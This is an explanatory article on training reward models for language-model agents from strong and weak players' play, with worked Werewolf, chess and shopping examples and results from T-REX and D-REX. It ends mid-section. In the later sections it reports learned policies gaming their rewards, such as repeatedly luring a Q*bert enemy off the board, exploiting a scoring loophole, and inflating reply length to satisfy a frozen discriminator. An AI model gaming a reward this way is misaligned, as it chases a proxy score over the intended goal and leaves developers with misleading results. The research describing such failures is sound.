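# Using weak players' actions as negative examples when training a reward model for language-model agents

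## Reward models, demonstrations and players of different strength

A reward model is trained to score the actions of an AI system. Developers use the scores to select the system's actions or to train the system further. To build a reward model for a system that plays games or carries out tasks, a developer can collect actions from strong and weak players and train the model to score the strong players' actions high and the weak players' actions low. The weak players' actions then serve as negative examples, which are actions that a model is trained to score low or make less likely. This may not work, because weak players also do many things right, and the training treats those actions as bad examples too.

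### Agents, policies and demonstrations

A language-model agent is a large language model that acts over many turns in an environment, such as an online shop, a computer's command line or a game. At each turn the agent receives an observation, such as the text of a web page, and responds with an action, which is also text. An action often has two parts, the reasoning and the command that the environment carries out (Choudhury, 2025, *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*). *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) defines the agent's policy as a mapping from the history so far to a probability for each possible action. In a language-model agent, the policy is the language model itself. A trajectory is the full sequence of observations and actions in one game or one attempt at a task.

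The party game Werewolf is a convenient small example because it is played mostly by talking. A few players are secretly werewolves, who know one another and kill a villager each night. One villager, the Seer, secretly checks one player each night to learn whether they are a werewolf. By day the survivors talk and vote one player out. The villagers win if they eliminate every werewolf before the werewolves kill too many villagers. For an agent playing the Seer, the observations are the other players' speeches and votes and the results of its own checks. Its actions are choosing whom to check, what to say and how to vote.

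A demonstration is a trajectory, recorded from a person or a machine, that a developer uses as training data. The simplest way to use one is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to give a high probability to whatever the demonstrator did in each situation. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, point out that supervised fine-tuning, a common method in which a language model learns to predict the next word of example texts, is behaviour cloning. The training does not take into account how good each action is, so if the demonstrations contain blunders, the policy learns to reproduce them roughly as often as they occur.

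### What a reward model does

In classical reinforcement learning, the environment supplies the reward, such as one point for a win, and the policy learns by trial and error to collect more of it. For language models, developers often use a trained reward model instead. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that this gives the developer flexibility and control but adds complexity. In the best-known version, people compare pairs of answers and the reward model learns to score the preferred answer higher.

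A reward can also be learned from demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would lead to the demonstrators' actions if an agent maximised it, whereas behaviour cloning copies the actions directly. A discriminator, a classifier that tells two sources of behaviour apart, can supply such a reward. If one source is strong play and the other is weak play, the discriminator's output becomes a reward for playing like the strong players and unlike the weak ones.

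A process reward model scores each step of an attempt, while some other reward models score only the finished attempt. In Choudhury's version, a step's score estimates the reward the agent can expect by the end of the task if it takes that action and then follows its current policy. If a win is worth 1, a loss is worth 0 and later rewards are not discounted, a score of 0.8 is an estimated 80% chance of winning.

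Developers use these scores in two main ways. The easier one, called best-of-N selection, leaves the policy unchanged. At each turn the agent generates several candidate actions, the reward model scores them, and the agent carries out the highest-scoring one. Suppose an agent in a text game must heat a mug and has not yet found one. It generates "go to shelf 1", "go to microwave 1" and "go to bed 1". If the reward model gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the agent goes to the shelf. This method cannot select an action that the agent did not generate.

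The other way is reinforcement learning, which changes the policy itself so that high-scoring actions become more probable. Training then maximises roughly this quantity:

average reward-model score − β × (drift from a reference policy)

The drift term is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two policies give every action the same probability and grows as those probabilities differ more. The number β sets how strongly drift is penalised. Developers include the penalty because a reward model only approximates the real goal, and a policy optimised hard against it can end up choosing actions that score well but achieve nothing. The reference policy is commonly the language model before reinforcement learning. Choudhury instead uses the policy from the previous round of training, because the reward model was trained on that policy's behaviour and its scores become less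 reliable as the new policy moves away from it.

### How to measure a player's strength

The simplest measure of a player's strength is the win rate, the share of games the player wins. It depends on the opposition, so winning 60% of games against beginners may show less skill than winning 40% against champions. Elo ratings, which come from chess, account for the opponent's strength. A player rated R_A should score, on average, 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)) points per game against a player rated R_B, with a draw counting as half a point. A 200-point rating lead predicts an average score of about 0.76. After each game, the ratings rise or fall according to how far the result differed from the prediction.

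Language models also have ratings. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, describes a public platform where models play chess and Werewolf against one another, with a leaderboard for each game. Team games make rating harder because teammates win or lose together, and because a model may lie well as a werewolf but reason badly as a villager. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* therefore lists separate Elo ratings for each model as werewolf and as villager.

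Many tasks have no opponent, and the usual measure for these is the task success rate, the share of attempts that reach the goal. Choudhury, for example, counts how many household tasks an agent completes in the text game ALFWorld, with at most 30 actions per task.

Win rates, ratings and success rates average over many games or attempts, so a low one identifies a weak player but not which of that player's moves were poor.

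### Weak players, lost games and bad actions

"Weak" describes a player's average results, "lost" or "failed" describes one trajectory, and "bad" describes one action in one situation. The three tend to occur together, which is why people use one as evidence of another. Each can also occur alone:

- **A weak player.** A beginner plays the Seer, checks a player who has been oddly quiet, finds a werewolf and says so clearly. The village votes the werewolf out and goes on to win. The player is weak on average, but the game was a win and the action was good.
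- **A lost game.** An expert Seer makes a sensible choice of whom to check on the first night, and the werewolves happen to kill the Seer that same night. The village never recovers, though the expert did nothing wrong.
- **A bad action.** A chess master leaves a rook undefended. The opponent overlooks it, and the master wins.

Chess programs can estimate each side's chance of winning from any position, so *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) can define a blunder exactly, as a move that lowers the mover's estimated chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points compared with the best move available. Single moves are much harder to judge in a conversation game. *Multi-agent KTO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that a team's victory in Werewolf does not show that each member played well, and that both winners and losers make good and poor decisions, even in experts'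 games.

A single trajectory can contain both good and bad actions. *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning* (Lan, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from WebShop, a simulated online shop. The agent, a GPT-3 model that served as the "expert" for a smaller one, was asked to find a black living-room wall lamp for under 100 dollars. It clicked on a table lamp by mistake, noticed the error, and went back to search again, but still failed the task. A developer who marks the whole trajectory as bad would mark the good decision to go back as bad, along with the mistaken click.

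Whether an attempt counts as a failure also depends on the goal. An agent that buys a 60-dollar shirt for a customer with a 40-dollar limit has failed, but the same trajectory correctly shows how to buy a shirt for a customer with a 70-dollar limit. *AgentHER* (2026) bases a training method on this observation, in which failed attempts are given new goals.

### Four uses of weak play

Suppose a developer wants to train an agent to play the Seer and has records of two human Seers in the same position. Both learned during the night that Player 5 is a werewolf. The strong Seer announces this the next morning and asks the village to vote together against Player 5. The weak Seer says "I have nothing to report" and votes for Player 3, as most of the players do. The developer can do four things with the weak Seer's record.

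One option is to use behaviour cloning on all the records, including those of weak play. The resulting agent speaks up about as often as the recorded Seers did, so if three quarters of them kept quiet in this position, the agent will keep quiet about three quarters of the time. The advantage is that keeping every record leaves more data to train on. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhance Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Game Werewolf*, recorded about 18,800 sessions of human play on a public platform. They trained their system's decision-making component with behaviour cloning on the human data and reinforcement learning.

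A developer can discard the weak Seer's silence, which leaves the agent only the announcement to copy. Rating filtering does this by keeping only the games or actions of players above a chosen rating. Outcome filtering keeps the trajectories that ended in a win or a success, so it would keep the weak Seer's silence if the village happened to win anyway. Lan and colleagues describe outcome filtering as common practice for language agents, in which a small model first imitates a stronger model's successful attempts and then its own. Discarding keeps many mistakes out of the training data and makes the dataset smaller.

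**Imitating weak play under a label** means adding the player's strength to each record, training on everything, and asking for strong play when the agent is in use. The most developed examples come from board games. Maia-2, the chess model that Jiao and colleagues study, takes the position and both players' rating bands and predicts the move that a person in the band of the player to move would make, mistakes included. *Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games* (2025) describes a version of the Go program KataGo that also takes the players' ranks as input. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) mentions earlier work that uses a cruder label, fine-tuning a language model on incorrect trajectories with a prefix that marks them as negative.

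The developer can use the weak Seer's record as negative examples by training a reward model to score the strong Seer's announcement high and the weak Seer's "I have nothing to report" low. An agent that generates both sentences as candidates will then choose the announcement, and reinforcement learning will make the other reply rarer. If the developer discarded the record, they would have no direct way to mark that reply as a mistake. But the weak Seer may also have summarized the previous day's votes accurately in that game. Unless the developer sorts the record step by step, that summary will become a negative example too.

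The negative examples can come from the learning agent itself. InversePRM, one of Choudhury's methods, uses an expert's steps as positive examples and the steps of the learning agent, including its earlier versions, as negative ones. Developers can also judge each action on its own rather than by who took it. Ye and colleagues sort single steps into "desirable" and "unacceptable" using game rules, the other players' votes and a second language model that checks speeches for errors, so a strong player's mistake can be labelled unacceptable. A separate reward model is also optional. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy itself on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, and the weak Seer's sentence could be the rejected output in such a pair.

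### Why developers consider weak play at all

Expert play is scarce and expensive. Ye and colleagues collected 331 Werewolf games for training from 17 experienced players, whom they paid well above the average local salary. Wu and colleagues recorded more than fifty times as many Werewolf sessions from a public platform in spectator mode. The two datasets are not fully comparable because the 17 experts also wrote down the reasoning behind their decisions, which is part of why expert data is expensive. Weak play by machines is cheaper still, because a developer can run a small model, or an early version of the agent, for as many games as the computing budget allows.

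A player's strength matters mainly when no automatic check can grade every action, and such checks are uncommon. Sun and van der Schaar observe that most language-model tasks lack the rule-based rewards available in mathematics and coding, where a program can compare an answer with the correct one or run the code. Choudhury argues that writing a reward by hand is laborious and easy to get wrong because the designer must capture every condition of success and failure. But developers usually know who took each action. Even if they cannot tell whether a speech in Werewolf was good, they can tell that a beginner or a small model produced it, and can use this as a label with almost no extra work.

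Weak players' actions are easy to label as negative examples. The question is whether a reward model trained with these labels leads to better agents than the same strong play would alone, and under what conditions it leads to worse ones. Few experiments take their negative examples from weak human players. Most use smaller models, earlier versions of the same agent, or failed attempts by an otherwise capable model. A result for one of these sources may not hold for another, because a capable model's failed attempt may consist largely of sound steps, while a beginner's game may contain a mistake at every turn.

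## How a reward model is trained on strong and weak play

Training begins with trajectories, or records of play, from a strong group and a weak group of players. The developer splits each trajectory into steps. Each step keeps the position, meaning everything the player had seen and done up to that point, and the action the player then took. The developer labels a step 1 if a strong player took the action and 0 if a weak player did, without judging the action itself.

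Developers usually build the reward model from a language model. They replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, as *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) describes. The model takes the text of a position s and an action a and outputs a score, f(s, a). Training adjusts the model to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the scores disagree with the labels.

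### Two ways to compute the loss

The classification loss treats the task as guessing who acted. A function called the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns the score into a number D between 0 and 1, which is the model's estimate of the probability that a strong player took the action. The loss for one step is:

- −log D, if a strong player acted
- −log(1 − D), if a weak player acted

A score of 1.2 gives D = 0.77. With natural logarithms, the loss is then 0.26 if the player was strong and 1.46 if the player was weak, so training raises the score for strong play and lowers it more sharply for weak play. Choudhury explains that InversePRM, which uses a learning agent's own steps as the weak play, applies this loss to the change in score from one step to the next.

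The pairwise loss compares two actions, one from each group:

−log σ( f(s, a_strong) − f(s, a_weak) )

The loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which treats the chance of winning a contest as a function of the difference between two strengths. Elo ratings use the same curve with different units. If the strong player's action scores 1.2 and the weak player's scores 0.2, the loss is 0.31. Swapping the scores raises it to 1.31. Adding 5 to both scores doesn't change the loss, so a score is meaningful only relative to another score. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* reports differences in reward for this reason.

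Chen, Shih and Wu (2025), in *Strength Estimation and Human-Like Strength Adjustment in Games*, trained a pairwise model on games by human players, including weak ones. They collected 495,000 games of Go from an online server, 45,000 from each of eleven ranks, from mid-level amateurs to a top rank that includes professionals. In each round of training, they drew seven moves from every rank, averaged the moves' scores, and used an extended Bradley–Terry loss to push each rank's average above those of all weaker ranks. Given 15 games from one rank, the trained model identified the rank correctly more than 80% of the time.

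### What the score measures

It is possible to work out what an ideal model would output after training on unlimited data. Take one action in one position. Strong players choose it with probability p_strong and weak players with probability p_weak, and both groups supply equally many records of the position. This action's share of the average classification loss is proportional to:

−p_strong × log D − p_weak × log(1 − D)

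The loss is smallest where its derivative with respect to D is zero, which happens when p_strong / D = p_weak / (1 − D). Solving for D gives the ideal discriminator:

D = p_strong / (p_strong + p_weak)

If strong players choose an action three times as often as weak players do, D is 0.75. The score f is the logit of D, which is log(D / (1 − D)), so:

f(s, a) = log p_strong(a|s) − log p_weak(a|s)

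Here p(a|s) is the probability of choosing action a in position s. *InverseRLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) derives the same discriminator for whole language-model responses and uses its logit as the reward. The strong and weak groups can differ in size. With fifty times as many weak records as strong ones, every score drops by log 50, or about 3.9, but the ranking of the actions stays the same.

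The pairwise loss leads to the same place. Draw one action from each group in the same position, and consider only the pairs made up of actions a and b. The strong player chose a and the weak player b with probability p_strong(a) × p_weak(b), and the reverse happened with probability p_strong(b) × p_weak(a). The loss is smallest when σ(f(a) − f(b)) equals the first probability divided by the sum of the two, which requires:

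f(a) − f(b) = log( p_strong(a) / p_weak(a) ) − log( p_strong(b) / p_weak(b) )

So the score is again the log ratio, plus a constant that can differ from position to position. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, likewise note that the log ratio determines the order of the ideal pairwise scores. *Conservative Offline Robot Policy Learning via Posterior-Transition Reweighting* (2026) proves a related result for a model that must identify which of several candidate outcomes really followed a robot's action. The model's ideal scores are also log ratios plus a constant, which cancels when the model compares candidates.

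These formulas score an action by how much more often strong players choose it than weak players do. A high score is indirect evidence that the action is good, because strong players got their results by choosing better actions on the whole. But any other difference between the groups, including their phrasing, raises or lowers the score in the same way.

An experiment by Wiliński and colleagues suggests that a discriminator can be good at telling two players apart but less good at choosing among one player's actions. The strong player was GPT-5.1, the weak player was the smaller model GPT-OSS-20B, and the actions were single chat replies. The discriminator scored a reply from GPT-5.1 above one from the smaller model 83% of the time when the replies were for adults and 91% of the time when they were for children. The researchers then used it to choose the best of 16 replies by the smaller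 model. A judge model rated the chosen reply above a random alternative in 58% of the comparisons that were not ties. The researchers think the 16 replies may have been too alike for selection to achieve much. Still, a reward model has to choose among one player's actions, which is a different task from telling two players apart.

### One position with four moves

Suppose a position offers four moves. A is the best and B is a sound standard move. C is a tempting error, and D is a terrible blunder that even weak players rarely make.

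| Move | Strong players | Weak players | Ideal D | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, best move | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| B, sound standard move | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 |
| C, tempting error | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.17 | −1.56 |
| D, rare blunder | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0 |

The reward model scores A and C correctly, and it identifies the typical weak player's error without anyone having marked it as one. But B and D get the same score, because strong players choose each of them as often as weak players do. If an agent generates B, C and D as candidates, best-of-N selection will avoid C, but the scores give no basis for choosing the sound move over the blunder.

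A score can also be much too high. Another move that strong players try once in a hundred games and weak players once in a thousand scores 2.30, far above A. It might be a very good move, or it might be a gamble that usually fails and that only experienced players know about.

Scores similar to B's also appear in the Go data. Chen, Shih and Wu found that all eleven ranks score about the same on the first moves of a game, probably because weaker players memorise the openings that stronger players use.

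They also encountered a more extreme version of the problem with D, involving moves that nobody in the records makes. They put their model inside a search program, which looks ahead through possible moves, and steered the search towards moves whose scores were typical of a chosen rank. When set to the top rank, the program won only 4.4% of its games against a version of itself set to 5 dan. The search kept trying moves that people hardly ever play, and the model's scores for those moves were unreliable.

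The remedy was to add a twelfth rank below all the others, made by replacing the player's move in recorded positions with a random legal one. With that change, the program set to the top rank won 73.6% of its games. In chess, the same change raised the win rate from 23.6% to 84.8%. The two Go models were almost equally good at recognising ranks from human games, so a test on recorded play would not have revealed the fault.

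Adding random moves to the negative examples also fixes the four-move example. If half the negative examples come from weak players and half are random choices among the four moves, the scores become 0.78 for A, 0.09 for B, −1.37 for C and −1.91 for D. The blunder, D, now scores lowest because the random choices include it even though weak players avoid it.

### What happens when a policy is trained on the score

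Reinforcement learning with a drift penalty has an exact solution in a case this small. For a policy π and a reference policy π_ref, the quantity to maximise is:

Σ π(a) × [ f(a) − β × log( π(a) / π_ref(a) ) ]

Let Z be the sum of π_ref(a) × exp(f(a)/β) over all actions. The quantity above then equals β log Z minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between π and the policy π_ref(a) × exp(f(a)/β) / Z. That divergence is smallest, at zero, when the two policies are the same, so the best policy is:

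π(a) = π_ref(a) × exp( f(a)/β ) / Z

Since f is the log of p_strong / p_weak, exp(f) is that ratio. When β is 1 and the reference policy plays like the weak group, training produces p_weak × p_strong / p_weak, which is p_strong. The trained policy therefore matches the strong players' policy exactly, including their 2% of blunders.

Developers often start from a policy that already imitates the strong players. The trained policy is then proportional to p_strong² / p_weak, so it gives more probability than the strong players do to the actions they favor most relative to weak players.

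| Move | From the weak policy, β = 1 | From the strong policy, β = 1 | From the strong policy, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.013 | 0.007 |

The main attraction of using weak play as negative examples is that its contrast with strong play shows how to improve on the strong players, whereas behaviour cloning on strong play can at best equal them. For example, suppose the four moves win 60%, 58%, 45% and 10% of games. The weak players then win 52.7% of games, the strong players win 57.2%, and the policy trained from the strong players' policy with β = 1 wins 58.8%.

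In the same table, the strong players made error C four times as often as blunder D, but after training D is more likely than C, and with β at 0.5 it is more than five times as likely. The training suppresses the errors that distinguish weak players and has much less effect on errors that everyone makes. It also suppresses B, which was a sound action. If A wins only 50% of games and B wins 60%, so that strong players have been choosing A too often, the same training lowers the win rate from 51.8% to 51.4%, because it amplifies the strong players' bias towards A as well as their skill.

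Moving a policy further along the log ratio between strong and weak play would always be an improvement if strong players differed from weak ones exactly as a policy trained on the true reward differs from its starting point. The log ratio would then measure quality. *DeepVideo-R1* (2025), a paper on fine-tuning models for video, shows this by rearranging the formula for the best policy, which gives a reward equal to β times the log ratio between the trained policy and the old one, plus a constant. *DreOPD* (2026), a paper on flow-matching models, a class of generative models, makes the same assumption and shows that as the policy moves further along the log ratio, the average true reward changes at a rate proportional to the variance of the reward, which is never negative. Human players will rarely meet this condition. It requires strong players to avoid the worst move more strongly than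 any other, and in the four-move example they do not avoid D that strongly.

Wiliński and colleagues took a small model that had already imitated GPT-5.1's replies and trained it against a discriminator that they did not update. The discriminator had learned to give higher scores to longer replies, so the policy's replies grew from an average of 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the discriminator nearly always scored the policy's replies above GPT-5.1's. The policy won 58% of decided comparisons with the original model, down from 79% after imitation alone. When the researchers kept retraining the discriminator on the policy's latest replies, the average length stayed near 648 tokens and its win rate rose to 86%.

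### When most of the negative examples are good actions

Many of the negative labels seem to be wrong, because even weak players choose a sound action most of the time. Suppose strong players make a mistake in 8% of positions and weak players in 20%. Then 80% of the negative examples are sound actions, and their label of 0 would be false if it meant "bad action".

The scores come out right anyway, provided both groups face the same positions:

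- sound action: log(0.92 / 0.80) = +0.14
- mistake: log(0.08 / 0.20) = −0.92

Sound actions are slightly more common among the positive examples than among the negative ones, so their opposing effects on the model's scores for these actions nearly cancel. Mistakes are two and a half times as common among the negative examples, so the positive examples do little to offset the negative ones. The label 0 means "a weak player did this", so it is correct even when the action is sound.

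A discriminator that judged only soundness would be right about who acted 56% of the time, barely better than chance. That low accuracy is acceptable here, because a discriminator that did much better would have to be using something other than soundness, which could be a subtler kind of skill or a source cue.

The cancellation needs a lot of data. With ten records from each group, the strong players will by chance show at least as many mistakes as the weak ones in about a third of samples. Few positions recur even ten times, so the reward model has to learn what mistakes in different positions have in common. Chen, Shih and Wu's averages over seven moves serve a similar purpose by making the loss depend less on any single move.

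### When weak players reach different positions

In real records, strong and weak players do not face the same positions. Weak players get into trouble more often, so more of their recorded actions, whether good or bad, come from difficult positions.

Suppose a shopping agent can open the wrong product page, which strong players do on 8% of visits and weak players on 20%. The right response is to go back, which strong players do 90% of the time and weak players 80%. Among players already on the wrong page, going back should therefore score log(0.90 / 0.80), or +0.12. But a discriminator trained on the raw records also learns from how often each group opens the wrong page. Strong players open the wrong page and then go back on 7.2% of visits and weak players on 16%, so going back scores log(0.072 / 0.16), or −0.80, which is almost as low as the score for an outright mistake in the previous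 example.

Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, a survey of methods for comparing two processes through the sequences they produce, give the general rule. A classifier trained on histories together with actions learns the ratio for the two combined. As logarithms:

score = log( p_strong(s) / p_weak(s) ) + log( p_strong(a|s) / p_weak(a|s) )

In the shopping example, the first term is −0.92 and the second is +0.12. The first depends only on the position, so it doesn't affect how an agent ranks candidate actions in one position. Going back still scores higher than buying the wrong product, which scores −1.61. The term matters when scores from different positions are compared. A developer who used the scores to remove poor steps from the training data would remove the recovery. In reinforcement learning, where an agent collects rewards over a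 whole attempt, the agent can gain by steering towards positions that strong players often visit, whatever it does there. This may be useful if those positions are good ones, but not if strong players visit them only because they tend to get different tasks.

The comparison fails at positions that only weak players reach. For example, a chess beginner might lose the queen early and then defend well. If no strong player in the data reached such a position, every record of it is labeled 0, and no positive examples offset the labels on the good defensive moves. The label-noise argument depends on that offset. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) makes the same point about generative models: a ratio between two distributions can be estimated only where both have data, and elsewhere the network's output is unconstrained extrapolation. More records from the same players will not help. Chen,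 Zhuang and colleagues call treating missing overlap as noise a common misdiagnosis, because methods that reduce noise can make an estimate stable without making it correct.

When the two processes overlap only partly, the problem grows with the length of the trajectory. The survey measures how uneven the comparison is by the average squared ratio between the two processes, which is 1 when they are identical and 1.54 for the four-move position. If a game were made up of independent positions like that one, the figure would be about 74 after ten moves and about 400,000 after thirty. A developer who used weak players' games to estimate how strong players would do would then be relying on the very few games that happen to look strong throughout. Scoring single steps avoids multiplying the ratios, although errors in the step scores still add up over a long attempt.

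### How to compare players in the same position

The most direct method is to keep only the positions that occur in both groups' records. This works for chess openings but little else. Choudhury tried a version of it in the household text game ALFWorld, pairing actions that an agent took in the same state when one led to clearly better results. The labels came from results rather than the strength of the players, but the difficulty was the same, because any state that the agent visited only once had to be discarded. Far fewer states remained, even though the agent had made 70,000 attempts. The pairwise loss did no better than a loss that used all the data, and Choudhury suggests the smaller dataset as one explanation. Exact repeats would be even rarer in a game like Werewolf, where a position includes everything the players have said.

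Grouping similar positions provides more data but loses some accuracy. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) sorts states into clusters and, within each cluster, compares how often an agent takes an action in its best episodes with how often its current policy takes it. The agent's own ordinary play therefore serves as the "weak player". The method squeezes the log ratio into the range from −2 to 2, so that a very rare action cannot produce an enormous reward, and adds the result to the environment's reward as a bonus that fades during training. In the four-move example, the squeezed scores would be 0.67, 0, −1.30 and 0. The comparison depends on the quality of the clusters, and the original problem returns if the wrong product page and the right one land in the same cluster.

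Another approach is to train one policy to imitate strong players and another to imitate weak players. The difference between the log probabilities they assign to the same action in the same position then gives the score without a discriminator. The imitation models in *Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games* can be used this way for Go and chess, because they give the probability that a human player of a chosen rank would make each move in any position.

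*Beyond Imitation* (2025) does this with language models, token by token. Its strong player is a fine-tuned model, and its weak player is a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during fine-tuning. In one worked solution that multiplied 5 by 2.2 incorrectly, the wrong digit received a low reward. Subtracting the weaker model's log probability also removes a bias towards short answers, which arises because every extra token lowers the total log probability. The approach is weaker for positions that the group an imitation model was trained on almost never reaches, because the model's probabilities there are again extrapolations.

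A developer can also correct the score afterwards by training a second discriminator on the positions alone, without the actions. Its output estimates the first term in the formula above. Subtracting its output of −0.92 from the recovery's score of −0.80 gives the correct +0.12. This correction also requires overlap, because the term can't be estimated where one group has no records.

Only new play can fill that gap. When both players are language models, this is cheap because the developer can give the strong model the history of a weak model's attempt up to any step and record what the strong model would do next. When the players are people, the developer must pay experts to play on from beginners' positions, which uses up much of the saving that made weak play attractive.

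## What imitation-learning studies of poor demonstrations show

Robotics and video-game researchers have trained agents on poor demonstrations for more than a decade. Simulators and games provide a true score, so researchers can check directly whether a learned reward leads to better play. The weak players in most experiments are partly trained agents, but a few studies use people.

### T-REX: learning a reward from ranked play

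*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, an algorithm that learns a reward from demonstrations ranked from worst to best. A neural network assigns a reward to each state, and the rewards are added up over each trajectory. In training, the pairwise loss compares the totals of two trajectories instead of the scores of two actions.

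Twelve trajectories form only 66 pairs, so T-REX cuts them into thousands of shorter clips and labels a clip from a better trajectory as better than a clip from a worse one. Some of these labels are wrong because poor trajectories contain good stretches. T-REX learns a reward from the labeled clips, then uses reinforcement learning to train a policy on that reward.

A policy trained on a reward learned from ranked demonstrations can be better than every demonstrator. Suppose three robots run 2, 4 and 6 metres in the same time. Behaviour cloning can at best reproduce the 6-metre run. A reward that rises with speed fits the ranking and would also score an 8-metre run above all three, so training pushes the policy to run faster than any of them. However, the network isn't guaranteed to learn this reward, because a reward for some quirk in the fastest robot's gait would fit the ranking equally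 well.

Brown and colleagues generated demonstrations with copies of a reinforcement-learning agent, saved at intervals while it trained on the true reward. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, they used only the nine worst trajectories. The best of these covered 12.5 units, and the T-REX policy covered 46.9. A policy trained with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which rewards behaviour that a discriminator can't tell apart from the demonstrations, covered 7.4. In Ant, where a four-legged robot has to run, the T-REX policy trained on the better of two sets of demonstrations covered only 7.3 units, while the best demonstration covered 54.6. The learned reward also followed the true one less closely than in the other tasks.

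The researchers also tested T-REX on Atari games, with twelve demonstrations per game and the on-screen score hidden from the network. In some tests, the demonstrators were human novices. The table gives some of the scores.

| Game | Demonstrators | Best demonstration | T-REX policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | partly trained agents | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | partly trained agents | 84 | 587 |
| Q*bert | partly trained agents | 800 | 32,346 |
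| Pong | partly trained agents | −6 | −2 |
| Hero | partly trained agents | 13,235 | 0 |
| Q*bert | human novices | 875 | 6,869 |
| Space Invaders | human novices | 470 | 1,092 |
| Video Pinball | human novices | 4,210 | 20,000 |
| Ms Pacman | human novices | 1,360 | 551 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | human novices | 2,600 | 0 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games where partly trained agents gave the demonstrations, and in three of the five where novices did. Brown and colleagues think it failed at Hero, Ms Pacman and Montezuma's Revenge because all three require the player to find a way through a maze while balancing several objectives.

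These scores are the best of three training runs, and a high score doesn't always mean the learned reward was good. In Q*bert, with partly trained agents as demonstrators, the learned reward followed the true score poorly. The policy got its points by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstrator had done. A policy can also beat a very weak player and still be far from good. T-REX scored 747 in Seaquest against a best demonstration of 600, but another team's demonstrations for that game reached 101,120.

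In one version of the experiment, Brown and colleagues ranked the running robots' trajectories by when each copy of the agent was saved, ignoring how well each run went. This comes close to labelling play by who produced it. On the worst HalfCheetah demonstrations, this ranking gave a distance of 51.4, compared with 46.9 for the ranking by true score. On the worst demonstrations for Hopper, a one-legged robot, it gave 10.7, which was below the true-score ranking's 15.1 but well above the best demonstration's 3.7. So labels based only on the player's strength can be enough when the weak players are earlier versions of the same agent and there are many levels of strength.

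### D-REX: making weaker play by adding noise

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, removed the need for anyone to rank the demonstrations. Their algorithm, D-REX, manufactures its own weak players in four steps:

1. Behaviour cloning trains a policy on the demonstrations.
2. D-REX adds noise to the policy. At a noise level of 0.25, for example, the policy takes a random action a quarter of the time.
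3. D-REX records play at several noise levels and ranks the recordings, with less noise counting as better.
4. T-REX learns a reward from this ranking, and reinforcement learning trains a new policy on that reward.

The method assumes that the cloned policy is much better than random play and gets worse as noise increases. Brown and colleagues checked this in two robot tasks and seven Atari games and found that scores fell almost steadily as noise increased. Comparing noise levels helps show which behaviors matter. If a robot falls over more often at higher noise levels, falling is probably bad, while a behavior that occurs equally often at every level is probably irrelevant.

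D-REX's noisiest player acts entirely at random, so it makes blunders that even weak human players avoid, like the random moves in the four-move example. But noise imitates a beginner's habits poorly. If the original demonstrator always falls into the same trap, the cloned policy will too, most reliably when there is no noise, so D-REX would tend to reward falling into the trap.

D-REX learned from demonstrations by partly trained agents, with one trajectory per robot task and ten per Atari game. It beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks. It raised the score from 188 to 973 in HalfCheetah and from 1,168 to 2,072 in Hopper, where GAIL scored higher, at 2,700. The average improvement across the Atari games was 39%, excluding Q*bert, where the policy exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points.

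Pong was the game in which D-REX failed. Its policy averaged −9.5 points, compared with 3.7 for the demonstrators and 8.6 for plain behaviour cloning. Pong was also the only Atari game in which D-REX did not beat an agent rewarded with one point for every step it stayed alive, so in the other games the learned reward reflected more than a preference for long games.

Brown and colleagues also proved a condition that guarantees a better policy than the demonstrator's, for rewards that are weighted sums of features. Let δ be the largest error in the learned reward at any state and γ the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards. The trained policy beats the demonstrator if:

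best possible return − demonstrator's return > 2δ / (1 − γ) + e

The term e is the largest difference between the trained policy and the best policy in how often they encounter any one feature. With γ at 0.99 and δ at 0.01, the first term on the right is 2, so the demonstrator must fall more than 2 points short of the best possible return. Weaker demonstrators are therefore easier to beat, but the condition is hard to check in practice because δ covers every state, including those no demonstrator reached.

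### What coarse labels lose

T-REX and D-REX rank play at many levels of strength, but a developer with only a strong group and a weak group has just two levels. A small experiment by Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, helps show what is lost with only two. Their algorithm, Bayesian REX, uses the same pairwise comparisons as T-REX. It draws a large sample of possible reward functions, favouring those that explain the rankings well. The researchers then computed the best policy for the average of the sample.

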